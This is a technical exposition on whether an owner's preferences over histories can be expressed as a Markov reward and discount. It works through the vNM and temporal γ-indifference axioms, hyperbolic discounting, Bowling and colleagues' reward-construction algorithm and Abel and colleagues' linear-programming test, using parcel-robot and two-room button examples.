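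A goal can also fail even if the owner's ranking of guaranteed outcomes stays the same, so checking that ranking is not enough. Suppose the robot lost a parcel this morning, and the loss made its owner more cautious. The owner still ranks Fast above Slow and Slow above Lost, but the break-even chance has risen from 0.8 to 0.95. Fast's lead over Slow was a quarter of Slow's lead over Lost before the loss, and is now one nineteenth. Multiplying both leads by the same γ(t) would have kept the ratio at a quarter, so no Markov reward fits this owner either.

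### A requirement of rationality or a modelling convenience

The owner who wants exactly one parcel doesn't seem confused. If temporal γ-indifference is a requirement of rationality, as many people think the vNM axioms are, something should be wrong with this goal. But the goal is fine if the axiom is a convenience for people who want Markov rewards, and the problem is then that a Markov reward can't express it.

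The main argument for treating the axiom as rational is that the past is over, so it shouldn't affect how an agent compares futures. In a Markov environment, the present state contains everything that helps to predict the future, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it reasonable to assume that it also contains everything needed to compare futures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes a closely related axiom, memorylessness, as "simple and reasonable" because it lets an agent forget past events and concentrate on future ones. Memorylessness requires only that a shared past never change the ranking of futures. The argument matches some of our judgements about good reasoning. For example, someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive is giving the past a weight it shouldn't have.

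But the step from predicting to comparing is doubtful. The robot can predict that one more trip will put one more parcel on the doorstep. Whether that is good depends on how many parcels the customer already has.

It would be more clearly irrational to make a plan and then abandon it only because time has passed. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day comes. Their condition, sequential consistency, rules out such changes of mind. It requires that A be better than B after a history h exactly when a plan that continues with A if h occurs is better than the same plan with B in place of A.

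This condition follows from independence and doesn't require temporal γ-indifference. If h occurs with probability p, the two plans are p(h·A) + (1 − p)C and p(h·B) + (1 − p)C, where C is whatever happens otherwise. Independence requires them to be ranked in the same order as h·A and h·B, so the vNM axioms ensure that plans and later choices agree. For example, the one-parcel owner plans for the robot to deliver once and then wait, and after the delivery still wants it to wait.

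Pitis makes a similar separation. He includes dynamic consistency, the agreement between plans made before an action and choices made after it, among his axioms of rationality. That preferences don't depend on history is only an assumption, which he calls Markov preference, and he suggests four ways to justify it:

- by considering only the first moment, when there is no history yet;
- by pointing out that the usual ways of scoring policies in a Markov decision process imply it;
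- by treating it as a constraint on the design of agents, since many of them cannot take account of history;
- by constructing internal states that group together the histories after which the preferences are the same.

None of the four shows that caring about the past is irrational. The last allows for it by including the relevant past in the agent's state.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives this separation a fuller mathematical treatment. It studies decision makers whose tastes and attitudes to risk change with the wealth or habits they have built up. Under one of its axioms, dynamic consistency, if one plan is at least as good as another in every state that might come next, given the history so far, then it is at least as good now. Together with several other conditions, this yields a utility that can still be computed recursively,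 although the rule for combining the present with the future may depend on the whole history. The cautious parcel owner could be coherent in this sense. Dependence on the past makes planning take more computation, because the number of histories grows with every step, but it needn't lead people to reject their own earlier plans.

The way researchers use temporal γ-indifference also suggests that they adopt it for convenience. Bowling and colleagues derived it by asking what a Markov reward requires, and others have changed it to suit their objectives. Shakerinava and colleagues use a version with a constant γ to obtain ordinary discounting. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) introduces a variant called Fixed Discount Indifference for a similar reason, because its results concern objectives with one fixed discount.

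Assuming the axiom is still convenient. Pitis argues that without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences, nobody could infer much about future behaviour from past experience, and learning would be impossible. That is a good reason to look for goals that satisfy the axiom, or to redescribe goals until they do, but it isn't evidence that people whose goals violate it are mistaken. Abel and colleagues warn in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom depends largely on what a transition records. An owner who cares about something in the past that the robot's latest observation leaves out has reason to expect the goal to violate the axiom, however rational the goal may be.

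## Conditions on time and the discount factors they produce

A preference that satisfies temporal γ-indifference also determines the discount, so an owner whose goal meets this condition can't choose γ for convenience. The owner can often predict the discount from simpler questions about how the beginning of a history affects the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh turn such questions into three increasingly strong axioms: memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness.

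### From memorylessness to potentials

Suppose the agent is a walker at the earlier junction, with the hill and river routes and the left and right exits. Taken alone, the hill is worth 3 to the walker, the river 1, the left exit 4 and the right exit 2.

Memorylessness requires that A ≽ B if and only if t·A ≽ t·B, for every transition t and all lotteries A and B that can follow it. A walker who prefers the left exit must prefer it after either route. With the vNM axioms, this gives

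u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. The formula follows from the uniqueness part of the vNM theorem. For a given t, u(A) and u(t·A) rank the possible continuations in the same order, so one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Its constant is r(t) and its scale is m(t).

Suppose the hill leaves the walker too tired to enjoy much afterwards (m = 0.25), while a swim in the river doubles the pleasure of what follows (m = 2):

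- Hill, then left: 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4
- Hill, then right: 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5
- River, then left: 1 + 2 × 4 = 9
- River, then right: 1 + 2 × 2 = 5

The walker prefers left to right after either route, as memorylessness requires. But the walker also prefers "river, then right" to "hill, then left", despite preferring the hill to the river and left to right when comparing them separately. Memorylessness does not determine that comparison. Exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion, has the same form.

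Additivity closes the gap. If

p(h₁·A) + (1 − p)C ≽ p(h₁·B) + (1 − p)D

then the same must hold with h₂ in place of h₁, for any two histories that end in the same state. When C and D are the same, this only protects the order of A and B. When they differ, the comparison depends on how far A is ahead of B relative to how far D is ahead of C, so changing the shared beginning must not change the size of A's lead. The multiplier is therefore 1, and utility is a plain sum:

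u(t·h) = r(t) + u(h)

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. If memorylessness holds, it can be replaced by a simpler condition, which they trace to Meyer. Consider two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first is between "hill, then left" and "river, then right", and the second is between "hill, then right" and "river, then left". Both give each route and each exit a 50% chance, so someone who adds up the values of the parts is indifferent between them. The walker with the tired legs isn't, because the first gamble is worth 4.5 and the second 6.25. If both multipliers were 1, each gamble would be worth 5.

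An owner with additive preferences only needs to rank lotteries from the starting state. The utility of any later stretch of a history is then the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the part before that stretch.

Path-obliviousness goes further and lets only the starting state and the final state matter. Utility is then a difference of potentials:

u(h) = φ(final state) − φ(starting state)

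The theorem assumes that some state leads to all the others. φ can take any value at that state, and its value at each other state is that number plus the utility of any path there. For the walker, the hill route and the river route must now be equally good, since they connect the same two places, and a round trip has zero utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as suitable cases, though the swimmer's state would have to include the elapsed time. They suggest gymnastics and diving as unsuitable cases, because the manner of the performance counts.

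### How these axioms relate to temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the vNM axioms, additivity is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference with γ(t) = 1 for every transition. They also state that memorylessness is equivalent to temporal γ-indifference if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. This equivalence holds for positive γ(t), the case their proof covers, but fails at 0.

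Suppose the parcel robot's owner cares about nothing that happens after the handover. Then γ is 0 for the handover, and all futures that follow it are equally good. Before the handover, the owner still prefers some futures to others. The two-way form of memorylessness doesn't allow this, because it requires futures that are equally good after the handover to be equally good without it.

In 2025, Shakerinava and colleagues repaired the axiom by requiring each event either to preserve the ranking of all futures or to make all futures equally good. They call the second kind of event terminal, and it has a multiplier of 0. The change matters in practice because a discount of 0 is the usual way to represent the end of an episode.

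The repaired axiom still allows multipliers above 1. Temporal γ-indifference excludes them because Bowling and colleagues restrict γ(t) to numbers from 0 to 1. The algebra in their proof of the Markov Reward Theorem would also work for larger numbers, so an owner who thinks some events make the future matter more can still use a recursive formula.

### Pitis's seven axioms

Pitis had already derived a variable discount in 2019 from preferences over prospects, which are pairs of a state and a policy. The first four of the seven axioms are the vNM axioms restated for strict preference. Independence and continuity are largely unchanged, while asymmetry and negative transitivity replace completeness and transitivity. Asymmetry requires that if p is better than q, then q is not better than p. Negative transitivity means that if p is not better than q and q is not better than r, then p is not better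 than r.

The other three axioms are the irrelevance of unrealizable actions, dynamic consistency and horizon continuity, all of which we have already met. Together with the assumption that preferences don't depend on history, the seven axioms give

U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s, arrives in s′ and follows policy Π from there, and E is the average over the possible values of s′. The argument resembles the one for memorylessness. Dynamic consistency ensures that two utilities rank the same plans in the same order. Γ depends on s and a but not on s′, because Pitis requires consistency only before the environment determines s′.

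Every ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed discount below 1 satisfies all seven axioms. To show that the converse fails, Pitis describes someone who walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. The walker can jump down one level per step but can't climb back up. Staying forever on the high path has a utility of 50, on the middle path 0 and on the low path 100. Going down as fast as possible is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one. Staying on the same path for one step first lowers these values to 60 and 70.

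If the discount is fixed at γ, these figures determine the rewards for staying on each path:

- High path: 60 = R + 70γ, so R = 60 − 70γ
- Middle path: 70 = R + 80γ, so R = 70 − 80γ

With a fixed discount γ, the middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ) at every step, which adds up to a lead of 10 over an endless walk, whatever the value of γ. But the walker considers the middle path 50 worse than the high one, so no fixed discount can work. A variable discount can work if, for example, staying on the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and staying on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

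Pitis stipulates the utilities, and it is hard to imagine a real walker who has them. They don't need to be realistic, because the argument requires only a coherent preference that a fixed discount can't express. But the argument doesn't show how often such preferences occur.

### The optimizing MDP

As mentioned earlier, a fixed discount can still give the best policy exactly the right utility. Write U* for the utility of behaving optimally from some point on. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

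R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ × E[U*(s′)]

and calls the result the optimizing MDP. It also gives the right utility to any plan that departs from the optimal policy for only the first step. On the cliff, with γ = 0.9, the rewards for staying on the high and middle paths come out as −3 and −2. The errors appear when the walker delays for longer:

| Plan, starting on the high path | True utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
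|---|---|---|
| Go down at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay one step, then go down | 60 | 60 |
| Stay two steps, then go down | 55 | 51 |
| Stay three steps, then go down | 52.5 | 42.9 |
| Stay forever | 50 | −30 |

These plans are still in the right order, but staying forever on the middle path has a value of −20, which ranks it above staying forever on the high path. The error is harmless to an agent that finds the optimal policy, but Pitis worries that general-purpose agents may never find that policy.

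### Discounts above 1

In Pitis's theory the "discount" can exceed 1 for some actions, provided that the distant future still fades in the long run. Suppose the walker tries to stay on the high path but trips half the time and slides to the middle path, then goes down from there for a utility of 80. If trying to stay has a reward of 25 and Γ = 1.2, its utility X satisfies

X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80)

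so X = 182.5. A walker who never tripped would collect an unbounded total, but the probability of never tripping is zero. At each step there is only a 50% chance of continuing, so the effective factor on X is 0.6.

Meyer and Epstein had ruled out discounts above 1 by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. With a discount above 1, repeatedly adding the same step to the front of a trajectory would multiply its utility by more than 1 each time and eventually break the bound. Pitis rejects the first assumption for the reason illustrated by the impossible chess game. The objection is convincing for a goal tied to one environment, but less so for a goal meant to apply everywhere, since a trajectory that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another.

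To use such preferences in a learning system, Pitis suggests supplying Γ alongside the reward, as Martha White had already proposed for practical reasons. Γ is hard to specify. Raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless stream of equal rewards by more than 10%, and the right figure also depends on how long a time step lasts. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) starts from the formula to explain policies that choose partly at random.

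### What a constant discount assumes

Most work in reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor, which corresponds to temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every transition. Economists arrived at constant discounting much earlier. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) studied preferences over infinite streams of consumption and derived impatience from a few simple postulates, including stationarity.

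Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) state the theory more cleanly in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*. In their notation, stationarity requires that ax ≽ ay if and only if x ≽ y, where ax is the stream that starts with consumption a and continues with x. In an example from HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

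Stationarity has the same form as memorylessness, which allows a different multiplier for every transition, so a constant discount factor needs a further condition. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it initial-tradeoff independence. It requires that if abx ≽ cdx for one continuation x, the same holds for every other continuation. With variable multipliers, x would contribute m(a)m(b)u(x) to the value of abx and m(c)m(d)u(x) to the value of cdx. Unless m(a)m(b) = m(c)m(d), changing x could reverse the ranking. The condition therefore excludes someone for whom a lavish day today makes the rest of life matter less.

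Many reinforcement learning researchers choose γ for reasons unrelated to preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a discount below 1 keeps returns finite over an infinite horizon and makes the standard updates converge, so researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) treats γ as part of the problem only when the objective itself is discounted. When the objective is undiscounted, a γ below 1 only makes estimates less noisy, while adding some bias.

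Their method learns a separate discount for each state, between 0.9 and 0.999. On a simulated humanoid, it raised a standard algorithm's average score from about 5,371 to about 6,908. Like Pitis's discounts, these vary by state, but they come from fitting value estimates, so we can't infer anyone's preferences from them.

### A discount as a chance of stopping

A constant discount can also represent a constant chance that the process ends, rather than impatience. Suppose the parcel robot has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after each transition, and its owner adds up rewards without discounting. On the slow route, the robot has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of surviving to hand over the parcel. The expected total is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, the same return we found earlier with γ = 0.9. If the interaction already has a chance T of ending at a given transition, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's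 conversion replaces T with 1 − γ(1 − T).

Policies rank the same under both interpretations, but the owner's goals differ. An impatient owner values a late delivery less, while an owner worried about breakdowns values it just as much but thinks it is less likely to happen. If the manufacturer builds a more reliable robot, the worried owner should use a discount factor closer to 1, but the impatient owner has no reason to change anything. A multiplier above 1 cannot be interpreted as the robot's chance of surviving, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

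### Long-run averages

Some owners don't discount at all and want the highest average reward per step over an endless task. Setting γ(t) = 1 and comparing running totals ranks policies correctly for these owners whenever the averages differ. Bowling and colleagues show that when the averages tie, the policy with the higher bias wins, where bias is the policy's total reward in excess of that average. This doesn't exactly match the owners' goal, because a policy can win through a bonus at the start, while an owner who cares only about the long-run average would be indifferent between the two policies.

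Such indifference also conflicts with one of Koopmans's postulates, sensitivity, by which some change in the first period alone must make a difference.

Ranking finite histories by their average reward violates temporal γ-indifference. Adding a transition t to the start of histories of length one halves the differences between their averages, while adding it to histories of length two reduces the differences to two thirds of their original size, so no single γ(t) fits both. But the average and the total rank histories of the same length identically, so an undiscounted reward still ranks policies correctly under the comparison that Bowling and colleagues use.

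### Why hyperbolic discounting doesn't fit

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of n steps has the weight 1/(1 + kn), where k is a positive number. The weights fall quickly at first and then more slowly. With k = 1, the first four weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the ratio of each weight to the one before it rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4. With a constant discount factor, this ratio would stay the same.

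Hyperbolic discounting produces the change of mind about $100 and $110. With k = 0.2 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so $100 today is better. After a delay of 100 days, $100 is worth 100/21 = 4.76 and $110 a day later is worth 110/21.2 = 5.19. Putting the same 100 uneventful days before both options reverses the preference. Memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference each rule out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues say that they don't address hyperbolic discounting. Adding two objectives with different constant discounts also gives weights that no single constant discount can match.

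According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), exponential discounting, which is discounting by a constant factor, is the only kind that is consistent over time. This is true if the agent measures delays afresh from each new present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows why that assumption matters by separating three properties of preferences over dated payments:

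- Stationarity: delaying both payments equally doesn't change their ranking.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the payments are, not on the calendar date.
- Time consistency: the ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as the dates approach.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Someone who discounts hyperbolically from each new present has time-invariant preferences that aren't stationary, so they can't be consistent. But preferences that aren't time-invariant can violate stationarity and still be consistent. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a post on umsu.de, describes a preference about wine on day 10 that violates stationarity although the person and their later self agree about it. Halevy also found that people can have one of these properties without another. In experiments with students who chose between payments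 a week apart, about half of those who changed their minds over time had stationary preferences.

Uncertainty about breakdowns can produce the same pattern without inconsistency. Suppose half of all robots have a 50% chance of breaking down at each step and the other half have a 10% chance, and the owner doesn't know which kind they have. The chances of surviving one, two and three steps are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427. The step-by-step factors are therefore about 0.7, 0.76 and 0.81, rising much as they do under hyperbolic discounting. A robot that survives the first step is more likely to be one of the sturdier kind, so the owner now expects a 76% chance that it survives the next, which matches the factor in the original plan.

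Whether a reward exists for a hyperbolic goal therefore depends on where the owner measures the delay from. If the delay runs from a fixed starting date and each transition records the step number, a variable discount of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on reproduces the hyperbolic weights for k = 1. The best action may then depend on the time as well as the situation, because the ratio between successive weights changes with time, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) points out. If the owner measures the delay afresh at each step, there is no single preference to represent, and someone has to decide which step's preferences the agent should follow. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) develops a method for optimising objectives with non-exponential discounting, but better optimisation doesn't resolve which preferences to use.

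### Choosing a form

| What the preference looks like | Form that follows |
|---|---|
| Only the starting and final states matter | φ(final state) − φ(starting state) |
| Each transition adds the same amount whatever comes before or after it | r(t) + u(h), with no discount |
| Every transition shrinks differences between futures by the same factor | r(t) + γu(h), with a constant γ |
| Some transitions shrink these differences more than others, or end the task | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
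| Some transitions make later differences matter more | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 1 for those transitions; in endless tasks the utilities must still converge |
| The long-run average matters most, and total reward breaks ties | Undiscounted rewards, comparing which total eventually stays ahead |
| Weights fall hyperbolically from a fixed starting date | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), if t records the step number |
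| Weights fall hyperbolically from each new present | No single reward and discount |
| Something in the past, missing from the latest transition, reverses the ranking of futures | No Markov reward unless the transition records more of the past |

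## Constructing the reward, or showing that none exists

An owner who knows what form their preference takes still needs to find the numerical values of the reward. Bowling and colleagues derive a reward and a discount from the owner's preferences over very short histories, without using any particular environment. Abel and colleagues start from one known environment with a given discount, and either find a reward for the goal or show that none exists.

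### Reading the reward off short histories

Under the Markov Reward Theorem, r(t) and γ(t) determine the utility of every history, however long. Histories of one or two steps are enough to find both. As in the theorem's proof, r(t) = u(t). If t happens twice, the recursive formula gives u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), and so

γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1

The algorithm in the appendix of Bowling and colleagues therefore uses only the empty history, each transition alone, and each transition repeated once:

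1. Sort these histories from worst to best by asking the owner to compare them in pairs.
2. For each history, find the gamble between the best and the worst that the owner considers exactly as good.
3. Take the chance of the best history in that gamble as the utility, then subtract the figure for ε from all of them, so that u(ε) = 0.
4. Set r(t) = u(t) and compute γ(t) from the formula.

Suppose there are two transitions, a and b, and the owner ranks b·b lowest and a·a highest:

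| History | Break-even chance of a·a | After subtracting 0.4 | Multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b·b | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| b | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| ε | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| a·a | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |

The last column gives r(a) = 2 and r(b) = −1. These values are rescaled only to make them easier to read, since the theorem determines the reward up to a positive scale factor. The discounts are γ(a) = 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 and γ(b) = (−2)/(−1) − 1 = 1.

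The continuity axiom guarantees that the gambles in step 2 exist, but the printed rule for finding them contains a mistake. It starts from a gamble that yields the worst history with probability 1. If the owner prefers the history in question to that gamble, the rule raises the probability to 1.5 instead of lowering it. Ordinary bisection works. The owner first compares the history with an even gamble, and each answer halves the interval containing the probability at which the owner is indifferent. Ten comparisons locate that probability to within about 0.001.

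Sorting the n transitions takes most of the running time, which grows roughly as n log n and doesn't depend on how long the agent will operate. But n is the number of possible observations times the number of actions, and a camera with only 100 black-and-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible images. So the method suits agents with few possible transitions, or owners who can group transitions into a few kinds.

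### Transitions with zero reward

The formula for γ(t) fails when r(t) = 0. If r(c) = 0 for a transition c, then u(c·c) = 0 + γ(c) × 0 = 0 whatever γ(c) is, so the formula divides zero by zero. The printed algorithm always has this problem, because its list of transitions includes ε, whose utility is 0 by definition.

The remedy is to put c in front of some other history h whose utility isn't zero. Rearranging the recursive formula gives

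γ(t) = (u(t·h) − r(t))/u(h)

If the owner's answers put u(c·a) at 1.6, then γ(c) = (1.6 − 0)/2 = 0.8.

Rewards close to zero also make the estimate of γ(t) unreliable, because nobody can state a break-even chance exactly. Suppose r(t) is 0.1 and u(t·t) is 0.15, so that γ(t) is 0.5, but each utility inferred from the owner's answers may be off by 0.05. The original formula could then return anything from −0.33 to 3. If we ask about t·a·a instead, whose utility is 0.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.6, the estimate lies between 0.46 and 0.54. It therefore makes sense to choose an h that the owner cares about strongly.

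### Testing what the algorithm assumes

Bowling and colleagues intend the algorithm for a preference that someone already knows to satisfy the five axioms. It doesn't test them. In the example, nobody has asked the owner about a·b, yet the reward and discount imply

u(a·b) = 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

On the original scale this is a break-even chance of 1.5/5 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the owner should be indifferent between a certain a·b and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of a·a and a 0.3 chance of b·b. If the owner's break-even chance is instead 0.5, then u(a·b) is 0.5, and the rearranged formula gives γ(a) = (0.5 − 2)/(−1) = 1.5, not the 0.5 calculated from the repeated history. No single γ(a) fits both answers, so the preference violates temporal γ-indifference.

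Sometimes the formula's output reveals a problem. For the owner who wanted exactly one parcel, it returns the discount of −1 mentioned earlier, which is not allowed.

But suppose the customer ordered two parcels. The first two deliveries are worth 1 each, and every further one subtracts 1. Then u(d) = 1 and u(d·d) = 2, so γ(d) = 1. Waiting has zero reward, and u(w·d) = 1 gives γ(w) = 1. These values also give the correct u(d·w), but they imply that d·d·d is worth 3, when the owner values it at 1. A robot with this reward will keep delivering for as long as it has parcels.

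Only a question about three steps reveals the problem. No finite number of questions can establish the axiom, since it covers histories of every length. In practice the owner has to test the histories that matter most and consider whether anything that accumulates, such as parcels on a doorstep, could change what they want.

### Turning a goal into linear constraints

Abel and colleagues don't assume any of the axioms about preferences over histories. They fix a finite environment, including its transition probabilities, start state and discount, and define the reward design problem as finding a Markov reward that expresses a given task in that environment. Their main positive theorem covers tasks given as sets of acceptable policies, policy orderings or trajectory orderings. For all three, provided that rewards may take infinitely many values, a polynomial-time algorithm outputs a suitable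 reward or reports that none exists. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

The method works because a policy's expected return is a linear function of the rewards. For each state and action, we can calculate how often the agent is expected to take that action there, with later visits discounted. For the parcel robot with γ = 0.9, these visit counts are:

- Road: take the road 1, drive on 0.9, hand over 0.81
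- Shortcut: take the shortcut 1, hand over 0.63, wait in the ditch 0.27

The 0.63 is 0.9 times the 0.7 chance of reaching the door. If we multiply each count by the reward for that action and add the results, we get 6.2 for the road and 5.3 for the shortcut, as before.

Now treat the rewards as unknowns. An owner who wants the road to beat the shortcut needs

x(road) + 0.9x(drive on) + 0.81x(hand over) > x(shortcut) + 0.63x(hand over) + 0.27x(wait)

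The visit counts are fixed numbers, so this is a linear inequality. A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time.

Setting every reward to zero makes all policies tie, so it isn't enough for the programme to require that a preferred policy be at least as good as the alternative. Abel and colleagues add a margin δ to the lower-ranked side of every strict comparison and maximise δ. If the largest δ is positive, the solution contains a reward that works, and if it is zero, no such reward exists. Doubling all the rewards would double the margin, so in practice the programme also needs a limit on the rewards, such as −1 to 1.

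For a policy ordering, each strict preference becomes an inequality with a margin, and each tie becomes an equation. A trajectory ordering is simpler because the programme uses each trajectory's discounted return and doesn't need transition probabilities.

A trajectory ordering can also reveal the mistake about the customer who ordered two parcels. The robot's observation never changes, so the only unknowns are one reward for delivering and one for waiting. The owner prefers d·d·w to d·d·d, so waiting must earn more than delivering on the third step. The owner also prefers d·d·w to d·w·w, so delivering must earn more than waiting on the second. No pair of rewards satisfies both conditions, so the programme shows that the first algorithm's output can't be right.

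However, an ordering of guaranteed trajectories leaves out attitudes to risk. Break-even answers can supply this information, and each adds a linear constraint on the rewards. For example, one answer might require the return of Slow to equal 0.8 times the return of Fast plus 0.2 times the return of Lost. The constraints are linear only if the discount γ is fixed, because an unknown γ would be multiplied by the unknown rewards.

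### Why a set of policies needs few comparisons

A set of acceptable policies seems to need far more constraints. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies. If Alice accepts only one, the reward must give it a higher value than each of the other 59,048.

Abel and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons. They compare the acceptable policies only with what they call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With one acceptable policy, ten states and two alternative actions in each, the fringe has 20 members. (The paper's stated bound on the size of the fringe omits the number of states, but the bound is still polynomial once we put it back.)

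It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with the fringe. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which implies that we can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time, without the return ever falling. Suppose a reward gives every acceptable policy a higher return than every fringe policy. If we start from an acceptable policy and improve it this way, we never leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside it would be in the fringe and have a lower return. So the optimal policies are acceptable.

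The path from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must enter the acceptable set, and the last policy before it first enters belongs to the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy. The constraints on the fringe therefore imply the constraints on all other unacceptable policies.

The running time is guaranteed to be polynomial in the length of Alice's list. If she accepts every policy that avoids the fire, or wants to rank all 59,049 policies, the list grows exponentially with the number of states.

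The guarantee also depends on allowing any numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem in which rewards can take only finitely many values is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle using rewards that can only be 0 or 1. Each true-or-false variable becomes two final states, one for "true" and one for "false". An action that leads to either state with equal probability must have an expected reward strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1. To require that at least one of three variables be true, the proof adds an action that leads to each of their "true" states with equal probability and must have an expected reward above 0. Any rewards that meet these requirements give a solution to the puzzle.

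### A goal for which no reward exists

In the entailment counterexample, Alice accepts only the policies that press different buttons in the two rooms. Write x₁ and x₂ for the rewards for buttons 1 and 2 in the first room, and y₁ and y₂ for those in the second. If the agent passes through each room once, the four policies have these returns:

- 1 then 2: x₁ + γy₂ (acceptable)
- 2 then 1: x₂ + γy₁ (acceptable)
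- 1 then 1: x₁ + γy₁ (unacceptable)
- 2 then 2: x₂ + γy₂ (unacceptable)

"1 then 2" must beat "1 then 1", so y₂ > y₁. But "2 then 1" must also beat "2 then 2", so y₁ > y₂, which is a contradiction. Neither inequality depends on the acceptable policies tying, so no reward works on either the strict or the lenient reading.

Abel and colleagues use this one example to prove their main negative theorem, which states that for each of the three kinds of task, there is an environment and a task of that kind that no Markov reward expresses. On the strict reading, her set is already a policy ordering, and she could also rank the two trajectories that use different buttons above the two that use the same button.

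A further proposition shows that changing the discount or how the rooms connect doesn't make the goal expressible as a reward. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, which implies that a policy is optimal if no change to a single action improves it. Changing one action in "2 then 1" gives either "1 then 1" or "2 then 2", which are both supposed to be worse, so "2 then 1" must be optimal. The same is true of "1 then 2". But if both are optimal, then button 1 is an optimal choice in each room, so "1 then 1" must be optimal as well, which contradicts the goal.

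*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a geometric version of the test. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its discounted visit counts. Some reward and some threshold separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no weighted average of the acceptable points equals a weighted average of the unacceptable points. Here, with γ = 0.9, an even mixture of the two acceptable policies has a discounted count of 0.5 for each button in the first room and 0.45 for each button in the second. An even mixture of the two unacceptable policies has the same counts. A policy's return is the sum of its counts weighted by the rewards, so the two mixtures have the same return under any reward, and no reward separates the policies. Whenever a linear programme of this kind has no solution, there is a pair of matching mixtures like this one,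 and Alice can use it to see which of her demands conflict.

Miura suggests that sets like this one violate the independence axiom, whereas Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Both can be right, depending on what Alice ranks. If she ranks visit counts, the two mixtures are the same to her, and independence can't hold. If she ranks lotteries over histories, the mixtures differ, because the first always produces different buttons and the second never does. Her preference can then satisfy independence, and the problem is how the past affects the future.

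Memorylessness also fails in that case, because button 2 is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed button 1 in the first, and the worse choice if it pressed button 2.

The argument depends on both first presses. Bowling and colleagues use only button 1 in their explanation, which isn't enough, because an owner who simply prefers button 2 in the second room would satisfy the axiom for a first press of button 1 with γ = 1.

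### Recognising such goals without a linear programme

The strict reading can be checked quickly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for some reward only if each state has a list of permitted actions and the set contains every policy that keeps to the lists. If every policy reaches every state, this condition is also sufficient, because a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others works.

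In the two rooms, the acceptable policies together use both buttons in both rooms, so the lists permit both buttons everywhere and the set would have to contain all four policies. The same reasoning rules out a reward for "always move in the same direction" on a grid, a goal that Abel and colleagues mention. Alice accepts four policies, one for each direction, so every direction is permitted on every square. On a grid with ten squares, the set would have to contain all 4¹⁰ policies, more than a million, most of which change direction from square to square.

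In their 2021 post, Abel and colleagues describe a more natural case, in which a robot must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Any reward that makes both circuits optimal also makes it optimal to take one step clockwise and then turn back, because each of those steps belongs to one of the circuits.

The check can give the wrong answer when an agent's early choices determine which states it reaches. Suppose Alice accepts any policy that goes left or right and behaves well on the side it visits, whatever it would do on the other side. She then accepts a policy that goes left and would behave badly only on the right, and one that goes right and would behave badly only on the left, but not one that goes left and behaves badly there. Her set of acceptable policies therefore doesn't have the required form, but a reward for good behaviour on either side still expresses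 her goal from the start state. The linear programme handles such cases correctly because the visit counts for the unvisited side are zero.

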